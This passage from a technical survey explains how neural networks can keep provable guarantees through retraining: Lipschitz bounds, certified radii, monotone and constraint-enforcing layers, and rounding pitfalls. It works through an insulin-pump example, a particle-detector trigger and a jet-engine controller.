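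Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into small groups and sorts each group without discarding any numbers. In the example, the sorted pair is $(|x|/\sqrt2,\ -|x|/\sqrt2)$. Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives exactly $|x|$. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function if each layer limits the total size of the weights entering each unit, instead of the spectral norm. They left open whether this also holds under the spectral-norm limit, although they found no function on which it failed in practice.

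ReLU recovers its expressiveness if each layer also passes on a copy of its input. A single unit is then enough for the absolute value, because $x - 2\max(0, x) = -|x|$. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that networks of such residual layers can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, but the pump has only one output. The pump's slope limit therefore passes the usefulness test, because these networks can closely approximate every dosing curve that respects the limit.

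### The certified radius

A classifier gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest score. Its margin at an input $x$ is the difference between the two highest scores. If the scores $F$ are 1-Lipschitz, the margin determines a distance within which moving the input cannot change the output.

1. Move the input by $\delta$. The list of scores moves by some vector $v$, with $\|v\| \le \|\delta\|$.
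2. The lead of the winning class $y$ over another class $j$ changes by $v_y - v_j$. In the worst case, $v$ lowers $y$ and raises $j$ by the same amount, $\|v\|/\sqrt2$ each.
3. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|$, and the answer stays the same as long as
$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$ instead of 1, the radius is divided by $L$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for other measures of distance, which replace the $\sqrt2$ with another number between 1 and 2.

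For a margin of 0.5, the radius is $0.5/\sqrt2 \approx 0.354$. Researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and state radii in steps of 1/255, because image files normally store 256 levels of brightness. This radius is about 90/255. Shifting one colour value of one pixel by 90 levels, or every value in a 32-by-32 colour picture by 1.6 levels, would not change the network's answer.

Computing this takes one run of the network, whereas a verifier may search for minutes. But a large margin is little evidence of robustness if the slope is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

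### What retraining preserves

The slope bound and the radius formula hold for any weights that retraining produces, so neither has to be proved again. The margins, however, depend on the training data. If retraining lowers the margin at some input from 0.5 to 0.05, the guaranteed radius there falls tenfold, from 0.354 to 0.035.

A certified radius also does not depend on whether the answer is right. Swapping two labels throughout the training data, as in the relabelling argument, makes a symmetric training method swap the two scores. Every margin stays the same, so the resulting wrong answers have the same certified radii as the right answers they replace. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and certified at a given radius. This has to be measured again after every update.

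Training can reward large margins, but this somewhat lowers ordinary accuracy. AOL, a design from 2022, classifies 71.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at radius 108/255. One of Hu and colleagues' networks, with 256 million parameters and no extra training data, classifies 85.0% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 43.3% at the same radius.

The highest figures published in 2025 and 2026 appear to be the ones Hu and colleagues report for their own networks. The table compares these networks with BRONet, a leading design from 2025. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

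| Dataset | Radius | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
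| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network with 7.5 times as many parameters had certified accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher at the small radius and 1.3 points higher at the larger one. Both networks also trained on computer-generated images. More data also raises certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

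### Monotone networks

The rule that the dose never rises when glucose falls means the slope of dose against glucose can't be negative. The oldest way to enforce this is to allow only non-negative weights between layers, for example by using $\theta^2$ as the weight where an ordinary network would use $\theta$. Every unit's output then rises or stays level when its inputs rise, and so does the network's output.

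With ReLU units, this constraint excludes too much. A ReLU curve bends upwards, and adding such curves with non-negative weights keeps that shape, so the slope never decreases as glucose rises. Suppose a wearer needs 0 units an hour at 100 mg/dL, 2 at 200 and 3 at 300. This curve meets all the pump's requirements, but its slope decreases. An upward-bending curve can't lie above the straight line between two of its points, so a network that is right at 100 and 300 gives at most 1.5 at 200. The network will be wrong by at least 0.25 units an hour at one or more of the three readings, however many neurons it has.

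A remedy is to add units that bend the other way, such as $\min(0, z)$. The curve $0.01\max(0, g - 100) + 0.01\min(0, g - 200) + 1$ passes through all three of the wearer's points, and all its weights are positive. Runje and Shankaranarayana proved in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) that networks mixing such units can approximate any continuous monotone function.

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, instead start with a network $h$ whose slope in each input lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, then add $\lambda$ times each input that should have a monotone effect. The slope in those inputs then lies between 0 and $2\lambda$. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) shows that this design can approximate any function that satisfies the same slope bound and is monotone in the chosen inputs.

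For the pump, $\lambda = 0.01$ is exactly what the specification needs:

$$f_\theta(g) = \mathrm{clip}\big(h_\theta(g) + 0.01\,g\big),$$

where $h_\theta$ is a GroupSort network with Lipschitz constant at most 0.01 and the clip keeps the rate between 0 and 5. Before clipping, the slope lies between 0 and 0.02. Clipping never makes a curve steeper or turns a rise into a fall. So all three requirements hold for every weight setting. The class also loses no safe dosing curve, because subtracting $0.01\,g$ from any safe curve leaves a function that is 0.01-Lipschitz, and $h_\theta$ can approximate it.

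### A particle detector that uses both rules

Kitouni and colleagues developed their design for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing a beauty quark. Protons collide visibly in the detector about 30 million times a second, and software called the trigger selects which collisions to keep. It reduces the data from 4 terabytes a second to 10 gigabytes a second, and the discarded data can't be recovered. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two small monotone Lipschitz networks in the trigger's second stage, each with four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units.

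Physicists knew before training whether some inputs should raise or lower the score. In the network for pairs of particle tracks, raising any of four of the nine inputs can never lower the score. Three of these measure momentum perpendicular to the beam, and one measures how clearly the tracks miss the collision point. This constraint matters most for undiscovered particles, which may live longer than any in the simulated training data. An unconstrained network might reject them because the training data contained nothing similar. The designers chose the slope limit to match the detector's resolution, so that small calibration errors can't shift the score far.

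Delaney and colleagues tested the two-track network on a simulated decay that they had left out of training. It kept more of the candidates that travelled unusually far than an unconstrained network of the same size did, and about as many of the others. At the very largest distances its efficiency fell again, because other inputs, which have no sign rule, also changed and looked more like background. The proof covers a rise in one input while the rest stay fixed, but a real particle's inputs seldom change one at a time.

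Kitouni and colleagues found that their network ran inference four times faster than the decision trees it replaced. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) lists the networks as part of the current trigger and reports that they perform better than the previous run's decision trees. LHCb's physicists train the networks offline and copy the weights into the trigger, so the networks don't learn during operation. Every retrained version has the same two guarantees.

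### A layer built on a conservation law

Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, obtain a fixed sign from an equation that the layer solves. The layer models a fixed amount $M$ of some resource for which several consumers compete. Their main example is RNA interference, in which a limited supply of guide molecules binds to sites on a cell's messenger RNA and silences genes. If $f$ is the amount left free, and $x_j$ sites of type $j$ are each occupied a fraction $\sigma_j(f)$ of the time, then

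$$M = f + \sum_j x_j\,\sigma_j(f), \qquad \text{for example with } \sigma_j(f) = \frac{f}{K_j + f}.$$

Training sets each $K_j$, which measures how weakly sites of type $j$ bind, and the layer solves the equation for $f$. For $M = 10$ and 12 sites with $K = 4$, the solution is $f = 4$ and each site is occupied half the time, since $4 + 12 \times \tfrac12 = 10$. Adding 12 more of these sites lowers $f$ to 2 and the occupancy to a third, since $2 + 24 \times \tfrac13 = 10$.

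The direction of this effect is the same for every positive $K$. Differentiating the equation gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = -\frac{\sigma_k(f)}{1 + \sum_j x_j\,\sigma_j'(f)}.$$

The numerator is positive and the denominator is at least 1, so more competitors always mean less free resource and lower occupancy for the others. Khodagholi and colleagues call the certificate "training-invariant". Their proof is short because it doesn't use the values of $K$, so neither the dataset nor the optimiser can affect the result.

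For a single pool, this depends on three conditions. Every $K$ must be positive, which the trained layer ensures by passing its raw output through a function that is always positive. Each occupancy must increase with $f$, from 0 towards 1. And the resource must be conserved in the real system, which is an assumption that no layer can enforce.

When several pools influence one another, the proof requires two further conditions. More free resource in one pool must not increase what another takes up, and the matrix of the equations' slopes must have an inverse with no negative entries. Keeping every $K$ positive doesn't guarantee either condition, so the proof doesn't justify calling coupled pools "training-invariant" unless the architecture also enforces both. Khodagholi and colleagues trained a layer with a single pool, where the matrix condition always holds. When they analyzed two pools,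 they found cases where weakening a site's binding increases the unwanted binding it was supposed to reduce, even though the matrix condition still holds.

The layer restricts the architecture because every weight setting has to solve an equation, and the guarantee comes from that restriction. The paper nevertheless contrasts the layer with monotone networks that restrict the architecture. The restriction did not reduce accuracy in the paper's test on measured gene silencing. Over ten training runs, the layer's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.112 with the measurements, against 0.095 for an ordinary network of almost the same size. Both correlations are weak, and their ranges across runs overlap.

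### What a bounded slope costs

Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters. Suppose $n$ training examples have inputs with $d$ dimensions and partly random labels, and a network with $p$ parameters of moderate size fits those labels more closely than the noise should allow. Then, leaving aside constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

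$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network needs roughly $n$ parameters to memorise $n$ labels, but about $nd$ to memorise them with a small slope, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 150 million. For ImageNet at its usual resolution, $nd$ is about 190 billion, roughly a hundred times the number of parameters in Hu and colleagues' largest network. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the law omits constants and assumes inputs that vary in all $d$ dimensions, which photographs don't.

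The law applies only to networks that memorise noise, and a network with a bounded slope need not do so. This is an advantage for the pump, because the wearer loses nothing if the slope limit prevents the network from reproducing every random jump in last month's log. The limit does harm when a real pattern is steep, for instance if a wearer needs a sharp increase in insulin above some reading.

Béthune and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argued that Lipschitz-bounded classifiers need not be less accurate, contrary to a common belief. A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so dividing all the scores by $L$ turns an $L$-Lipschitz classifier into a 1-Lipschitz one without changing any answers. The bound alone therefore doesn't limit accuracy. The division doesn't make the classifier more robust either. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000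 and a margin of 10, dividing by 1,000 reduces the margin to 0.01, and the certified radius stays at 0.007. Accuracy does conflict with large margins, and Béthune and colleagues showed that settings in the training loss control this tradeoff. Their argument doesn't apply to the pump, because its output is a dose, and dividing a dose by 1,000 changes the treatment.

The drawbacks of bounding the slope are much greater for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention layers update each word's vector with a weighted average over the other words, and the weights depend on products of the vectors. Like $x^2$, such a product gets steeper without limit as its inputs grow, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

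Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, rescaled attention, removed the usual normalisation layers and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare with a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, a network with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly, against 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Loosening the weight caps raised accuracy to 36.5% but also raised the bound to $10^{110}$. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text.

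With a bound of $10^{264}$, even a lead of 10 between two scores certifies a radius of only about $10^{-263}$. The true constant may be far lower, because multiplying the layers' separate bounds can overestimate it, as with the ten pairs of doubling and halving layers that seem to magnify a millionfold. Newhouse and colleagues found a hint of this in the network's internal values, which never exceeded 160 on a large batch of text, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But a certificate can use only a proven bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and Hu and colleagues left attention out of their design.

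### When rounding breaks the proof

All these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a common replacement for the sigmoid that computes $x/(|x| + 1)$, never decreases as $x$ rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed value is 0.9375 at 15 and 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. Automatic tools for checking program code offer little help so far. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict 11% of the time, a wrong one 3% of the time, and no verdict the rest of the time.

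A fall of less than a ten-millionth would not harm a wearer, but rounding errors can be much larger. Suppose training leaves a bias of one million in one of the pump's layers and the next layer subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, the two cancel and the slope stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a rate that should rise from 1.52 to 1.54 units an hour between two neighbouring readings instead rises from 1.5 to 1.5625, a jump of 0.0625 where the specification allows 0.02.

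Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked image classifiers in this way. Adding huge biases that cancel in exact arithmetic lowered a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. A certifier based on real arithmetic still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network refuted 370 certificates, 7.9% of the total. The same search found no false certificates for the original, honestly trained networks at the standard radii.

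The last result is reassuring for someone checking one trained network. It is less reassuring for someone certifying a whole class, because the certificate covers every weight setting, including the sabotaged ones. Limits on the weight matrices don't exclude the sabotaged settings, because biases have no effect on the Lipschitz constant.

The program that computes the bound can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found that an existing certifier could round the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights down to 0, which would make every answer look perfectly stable. Programs that apply spectral normalisation can also underestimate the norm of a matrix, because they usually use the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is 1.9 and the true norm is 2, the normalised layer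 has a constant of about 1.05 instead of 1, and the constants of thirty such layers multiply to 4.7. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so its estimation error doesn't push a layer's constant above 1.

Murray's solution keeps the real-number slope bound and adds a limit on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius. His certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted, and it still takes only milliseconds per input. But the rounding limit depends on the weights, so it must be recomputed after each update. To avoid that, the pump's designers would have to cap the biases in the architecture as well, and compute one rounding limit for the largest values the caps permit.

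## Layers that force every output into an allowed set

The pump's network ends in a clip, which keeps the rate between 0 and 5 units an hour whatever the earlier layers output. Researchers have extended this idea to networks with several outputs and to limits that change with the input.

Let $z = f_\theta(x)$ be the raw output and $C(x)$ the set of outputs that the specification allows at input $x$. The final layer applies a fixed rule that always returns a member of $C(x)$, so the network's final output is allowed for every $\theta$. The usual rule is projection, which keeps $z$ if it is allowed and otherwise moves it to the nearest allowed point.

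An allowed set that depends on the input needs some care. Suppose the pump must also deliver nothing when the sensor reads below 70. A layer could simply switch the pump off there, but a network that gives 1 unit an hour at 75 would then drop to 0 at 69, which breaks the slope limit. A ceiling that rises gradually avoids the jump:

$$c(g) = \min\big(5,\ 0.02\,\max(0,\ g - 70)\big).$$

The layer outputs the lower of the network's rate and $c(g)$. Both curves never fall and never climb by more than 0.02 per mg/dL, so their minimum has the same two properties and the pump's other guarantees still hold. The ceiling $c(g)$ also excludes no safe curve, because a rate that is 0 below 70 and climbs by at most 0.02 per mg/dL never exceeds it.

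### A formula for linear constraints

For several outputs at once, Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, use constraints of the form

$$b^l(x) \le A(x)\,y \le b^u(x).$$

Here $y$ is the list of outputs, each row of $A(x)$ forms one weighted sum of them, and $b^l(x)$ and $b^u(x)$ are the limits on those sums. All three may depend on the input but not on the weights. The last layer computes

$$P(z) = z + A^+\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b^l - Az) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Az - b^u)\big], \qquad A^+ = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

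The square brackets contain the amount by which each sum misses its limits, and $A^+$ turns those amounts into changes to the outputs.

Suppose the pump delivers a fast-acting insulin at rate $u_1$ and a slow-acting insulin at rate $u_2$, and the total rate may not exceed 5. Then $A$ is the row $(1, 1)$ and $A^+$ is the column $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A raw output of $(4, 3)$ totals 7, which is 2 too high, so the correction subtracts 1 from each rate and gives $(3, 2)$.

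The proof that this always works takes one step. Multiplying the formula by $A$ and using $AA^+ = I$ gives

$$A\,P(z) = Az + \mathrm{ReLU}(b^l - Az) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Az - b^u),$$

which is each weighted sum clipped to its own limits. Nothing in this calculation depends on how $z$ came about, so the constraints hold for all weights, including the random ones at the start of training.

The formula requires that, at every input, at least one output satisfies all the constraints. It also requires the rows of $A(x)$ to be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, because otherwise $(AA^\top)^{-1}$ doesn't exist. $A(x)$ therefore can't have more rows than the output has dimensions.

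That rank condition rules out some ordinary specifications. The two insulin rates should also not be negative, which makes three rows for two outputs. If the layer enforces only the limit on the total, it turns a raw output of $(7, 1)$ into $(5.5, -0.5)$, which has a negative rate. For such cases, Min and Azizan instead run an optimisation program inside the layer to find the nearest allowed point, here $(5, 0)$. This works for any convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) but takes longer than evaluating a formula. For the pump, a designer could avoid the problem by having the network output a total, clipped to between 0 and 5, and the fast-acting share of it, clipped to between 0 and 1.

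With more than one row, the formula doesn't generally return the nearest allowed point. It leaves unchanged every sum that was already within its limits, even if this requires a larger correction. Suppose $u_1$ must lie between 0 and 3 and the total must not exceed 5. The formula turns $(2, 5)$ into $(2, 3)$, although $(1, 4)$ is also allowed and is closer. If two rows are nearly parallel, the correction can be much larger than necessary. With rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, an excess of 1 in the second sum alone moves $u_2$ by 10. Such a layer can also magnify small changes in the raw output tenfold, whereas projection onto the nearest point of a fixed convex set never magnifies changes. A designer who also wants a slope limit has to include this factor of ten in the bound.

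Min and Azizan also proved that the layer keeps the network's expressive power. If $t(x)$ is any target function that obeys the constraints, then

$$\|P(z) - t(x)\| \le \big(1 + 2\,\|A^+\|\,\|A\|\big)\,\|z - t(x)\|.$$

If $A(x)$ is continuous on a closed, bounded set of inputs, the factor in front has a finite maximum $K$. HardNet then gets within $\varepsilon$ of the target if the unrestricted network gets within $\varepsilon/K$, which universal approximation allows. HardNet therefore passes the same usefulness test as the clip.

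As with the slope bounds, rounding can break the safety proof. It doesn't affect an ordinary clip, which returns either its input or one of its limits. But the HardNet formula adds and subtracts raw outputs, which can be very large. In 32-bit arithmetic with rounding at every step, the formula turns the raw output $(1{,}000{,}000{,}000,\ 20)$ into an output with a total of 32 instead of 5. Clipping the raw outputs to a moderate range first and setting the limit slightly below 5 would restore the guarantee.

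### What HardNet costs

Min and Azizan compared HardNet with an ordinary network, a network trained with a penalty for violations, and DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations with repeated small corrections. There were three tasks:

- fitting a curve that has to avoid certain regions, from 50 examples that don't cover the whole range;
- solving optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints;
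- steering a simulated vehicle around two obstacles.

In the table, lower scores are better, and the number in brackets is the average size of the worst violation. The last row gives results for a conventional solver on the optimisation problems and a conventional safety controller on the vehicle.

| Method | Curve: squared error | Optimisation: objective | Vehicle: cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.85 (3.16) | −27.43 (15.1) | 422 (158) |
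| Penalty | 2.36 (3.70) | −13.13 (0.4) | 480 (6.9) |
| DC3 | 1.15 (2.31) | −12.57 (0.0) | 480 (6.9) |
| HardNet | 0.16 (0.00) | −14.10 (0.0) | 519 (0.0) |
| Conventional method | – | −14.28 (0.0) | 948 (0.0) |

The ordinary network's scores on the last two tasks look good only because it ignored the constraints. HardNet came close to the solver's result in 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for the solver and 0.3 for the ordinary network. Training on this task took about 22 minutes for HardNet and 78 seconds for the ordinary network.

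HardNet's large advantage on the curve came from the regions without examples, where the constraints supplied information missing from the data. When the examples covered the whole range, its error was 0.06 and the ordinary network's was 0.04. The layer therefore doesn't replace data, though it may help a pump whose log contains few very high readings.

### Reordering a classifier's answers

A classifier outputs one score per class, and the order of the scores often matters more than their exact values. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces a final layer that enforces rules about this order. Each rule, called a safe-ordering constraint, consists of a condition $P$ on the input and a requirement $Q$ on the scores. $P$ can be anything a program can check. $Q$ combines comparisons such as $y_0 < y_1$ using "and"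 and "or".

The main example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks compress a 2-gigabyte lookup table and score five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Under one constraint, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Suppose it scores 100 in that case and the four turns score 900, 300, 140 and 500. The layer then does the following.

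1. It finds every constraint whose condition the input meets and checks the scores. Here they violate the constraint.
2. It lists the ways to satisfy the requirement. "Clear of conflict" must beat at least one of the four turns, so there are four ways.
3. It discards any way that contains a contradiction. To find these, it draws an arrow from the higher class to the lower one for each comparison and looks for a loop.
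4. Among the rest, it prefers those that let the original winner stay on top. Suppose it chooses the one in which "clear of conflict" beats the turn that scored 300.
5. It works out a complete order that respects this comparison and hands out the original five numbers in that order. "Clear of conflict" now scores 300 and the turns score 900, 140, 100 and 500.

The constraint now holds, and the recommended turn hasn't changed. Leino and colleagues proved that the layer keeps the network's top-ranked class whenever some permitted ordering ranks it first. So if the constraints never forbid the correct class, the correction never makes a correct answer wrong. The layer doesn't depend on the network's internals, so both results still hold after retraining.

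Nine of the ten standard safety properties for ACAS Xu fit this format. The tenth doesn't, because it sets a numerical limit on a score. Of the 45 original networks, 36 violated at least one property. With the new layer, all 45 satisfied the nine, and their accuracy on test data stayed at 100%. ART, a method that trains networks towards the same properties, also made all 45 safe, but accuracy fell to about 94%. The original training data aren't public, so the test labels came from the original networks. The 100% accuracy therefore shows only that the layer never changed the top advice at a test point.

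The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per decision for ACAS Xu and 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with 24 million parameters. The classifier's five highest scores had to fall within one family of classes, such as different kinds of fish. Without the layer, its outputs violated this constraint on about 98% of inputs. The layer's running time depends on the constraints and the number of classes, but not on the size of the network. In the worst case, it grows with the number of ways to combine the alternatives in all the constraints, although adding alternatives had little effect in the experiments.

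### Using a solver during training

A training program can also search for weights that make correcting outputs unnecessary. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) does this with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Ordinary gradient descent trains all the layers except the last. The solver then picks last-layer weights that satisfy the safety rule for every possible input and fit as many training examples as possible.

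The solver can't handle the whole network, so DeepSaDe uses the lowest and highest value of each input to calculate guaranteed limits on the values that can reach the last layer. The solver then requires the rule to hold for all values within those limits. If the rule refers to an input, as in "a person with a low salary and no credit history must be denied a loan", extra connections carry that input unchanged to the last layer.

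This proof depends on the earlier layers' weights. When gradient descent changes them, different values can reach the last layer, and the guarantee lapses until the solver has run again. DeepSaDe therefore saves each candidate network after the solver's step and before the next gradient step. Retraining the pump's network every month would mean running the solver each time, and ordinary fine-tuning would void the proof. DeepSaDe takes its input limits from the training data by default, so if the logged readings ran from 60 to 300, the proof would not cover a reading of 350. Setting the limits to the sensor's full range of 40 to 400 solves this.

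In one experiment, a network predicted a household's expenses, which could not exceed its income. Spending on going out could not exceed 5% of income. A network trained with a penalty obeyed the rules in 93.5% of test cases, but for 97% of the households in the data, a verifier found a similar input that led to a violation. DeepSaDe had no violations, but its squared error was 38.4 against 30.5, and training took 28 hours instead of 4 minutes. Across five tasks, Goyal and colleagues report that DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long to train as the alternatives. It lost the most accuracy when reading four handwritten digits whose sum had to exceed 10. DeepSaDe read all four correctly 6.6% of the time, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary network.

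The household rules limit two independent sums of five outputs, so HardNet's formula could enforce both limits for all weights without a solver. DeepSaDe is more useful for rules that no simple formula can enforce, provided the solver can handle them and the network rarely changes.

### A learning controller for jet engines

Two decades before HardNet, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York were trying to certify a network that would learn in service. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, they observed that neural networks were usually restricted to advisory roles because analytical ways to certify them were lacking. They wanted an argument about what the network can do, since evidence of a careful development process reveals little about its behaviour. The argument had to show that the network represents the intended function safely, behaves predictably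 while it learns, tolerates faulty inputs, and never produces a hazardous output.

Their design, published between 2004 and 2007, was the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network, or SCANN. It stores knowledge as fuzzy rules, such as "if glucose is high, deliver 3 units an hour", where "high" can be true to a degree. Engineers can write the initial rules, refine them through training and then read the result, which is hard to do with the weights of an ordinary network.

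The output of such rules is easy to bound. In a common type of fuzzy system, the output is an average of the rules' outputs, weighted by how well each rule applies. Suppose a reading of 180 is "moderate" to degree 0.7 and "high" to degree 0.3, and the rules for those levels set rates of 1 and 3 units an hour. The pump then delivers $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.6$ units an hour. If training can only move the first rule's rate between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second's between 2 and 4, the rate at 180 always lies between 0.95 and 2.25. If training can also change what counts as "high", the rate still lies between 0.5 and 4.

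For SCANN, the limits came from hazard analysis, in which engineers work out before deployment how a wrong output could contribute to an accident. They turn each such failure into a constraint that the rules must satisfy throughout learning. The safety argument then covers every function the network could learn within those constraints, so it is effectively a class-level certificate, though it isn't called one. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, concluded that this allows "certified learning" in highly critical roles.

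Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, worked through the whole safety process for a gas-turbine aircraft engine and tested SCANN in a computer model of the engine. The engine's main hazard is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. The best control settings change as an engine wears, and a controller that keeps learning can follow them. Kurd and Kelly reported that SCANN adapted to wear and would cost less than conventional approaches. A simulation can support the claim about adaptation, but it can't show that the hazard analysis found every hazard of a real engine.

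*Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, a later paper by the developers, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, describes serious weaknesses in the approach. The main one is that the limits are fixed. Engineers might normally keep the engine 6.6% away from surge, but a pilot about to hit another aircraft needs maximum thrust and should accept a margin of 1%. A network confined to the normal limits can't provide that thrust, however much it learns. Engineers also found it impractical to work out limits for controllers with many inputs, and an engine has several controllers that affect one another.

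Kurd and colleagues proposed a system that would reassess the risks during flight and change the limits itself. That would help in the emergency, but the original certificate would no longer be enough, because someone would also have to certify the software that sets the limits and the predictions it relies on. They also point out that even a correct change to the limits might cause a sudden jump in a controller's output.

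### Gaps, conflicts and missing information

Some allowed sets have gaps. Suppose the pump's motor can't run reliably below 0.5 units an hour, so the allowed rates are 0 and anything from 0.5 to 5. Projection still produces an allowed rate, and it at most doubles the error. If the raw rate is within $\varepsilon$ of an allowed target, the nearest allowed rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the raw rate, and so within $2\varepsilon$ of the target. But a raw rate of 0.24 becomes 0 and one of 0.26 becomes 0.5, which breaks the slope limit. No other layer can prevent this, because a continuous curve can't get from 0 to 0.5 without passing through the gap. The designers have to relax either the slope limit or the restriction to allowed rates.

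In higher dimensions, even finding the nearest point of a non-convex set can be slow. DC3 accepts non-linear constraints but doesn't generally guarantee that outputs satisfy them. Sometimes a better choice of output removes the difficulty. In HardNet's vehicle experiment, the safe positions are all those outside the two obstacles, which form a non-convex region. But staying safe at any given moment only requires a linear limit on the vehicle's acceleration. Deriving that limit requires a model of how the vehicle moves, which many runtime filters also need.

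Constraints can also conflict. The pump might have to deliver at least 1 unit an hour when glucose is above 250 mg/dL and at most 0.5 units an hour during exercise. If the wearer exercises at 260 mg/dL, no output satisfies both rules. HardNet assumes that this never happens, while Leino and colleagues' layer returns a "no answer" signal, which is of little use for controlling an aircraft in flight. Designers can look for conflicts before release and decide which rule takes priority. They need to do this only once because the constraints don't depend on the network's weights.

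Training can stall at the boundary of the allowed set. In the two-insulin example, the layer corrects the raw output $(4, 3)$ to $(3, 2)$. If the right answer is $(2, 1)$, the total needs to fall, but lowering the raw output slightly to $(3.9, 2.9)$ still gives $(3, 2)$. Because the error doesn't change, gradient descent stops adjusting the total. Min and Azizan reproduced this with a single training example. Training recovered when they added a second example or took larger steps, and they also suggest training without the layer for the first few rounds. A pump that learns from one reading at a time would benefit less from other examples. The guarantee still holds when training stalls, but the wearer may get a poor dose.

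A layer can enforce a rule only if it can determine when the rule applies. Recognising an object in a camera image is itself a learning problem, so Goyal and colleagues exclude rules that depend on it. A designer could add a second network to detect objects, but then the guarantee would hold only when that network was right. The pump likewise cannot account for insulin the wearer injects by hand unless the wearer enters the dose or the designers assume the worst case.

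An allowed output can still be bad. If every rate in the training log is 6, a pump with a simple clip learns to deliver 5 units an hour at every reading, even at 40 mg/dL. Under the gradual ceiling $c(g)$, the same log produces 0 units an hour at 40 mg/dL and 0.6 at 100. Narrower limits reduce the harm from bad data but also restrict what the network can learn from good data.

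## Learned controllers that remain stable whatever they learn

A pump can keep every dose within its limits and still harm its wearer through a sequence of doses. Each dose changes the wearer's glucose, the sensor measures the new level, and the network uses that reading to set the next dose. This loop is called feedback. Control engineers call the system being controlled, here the wearer's body, the plant.

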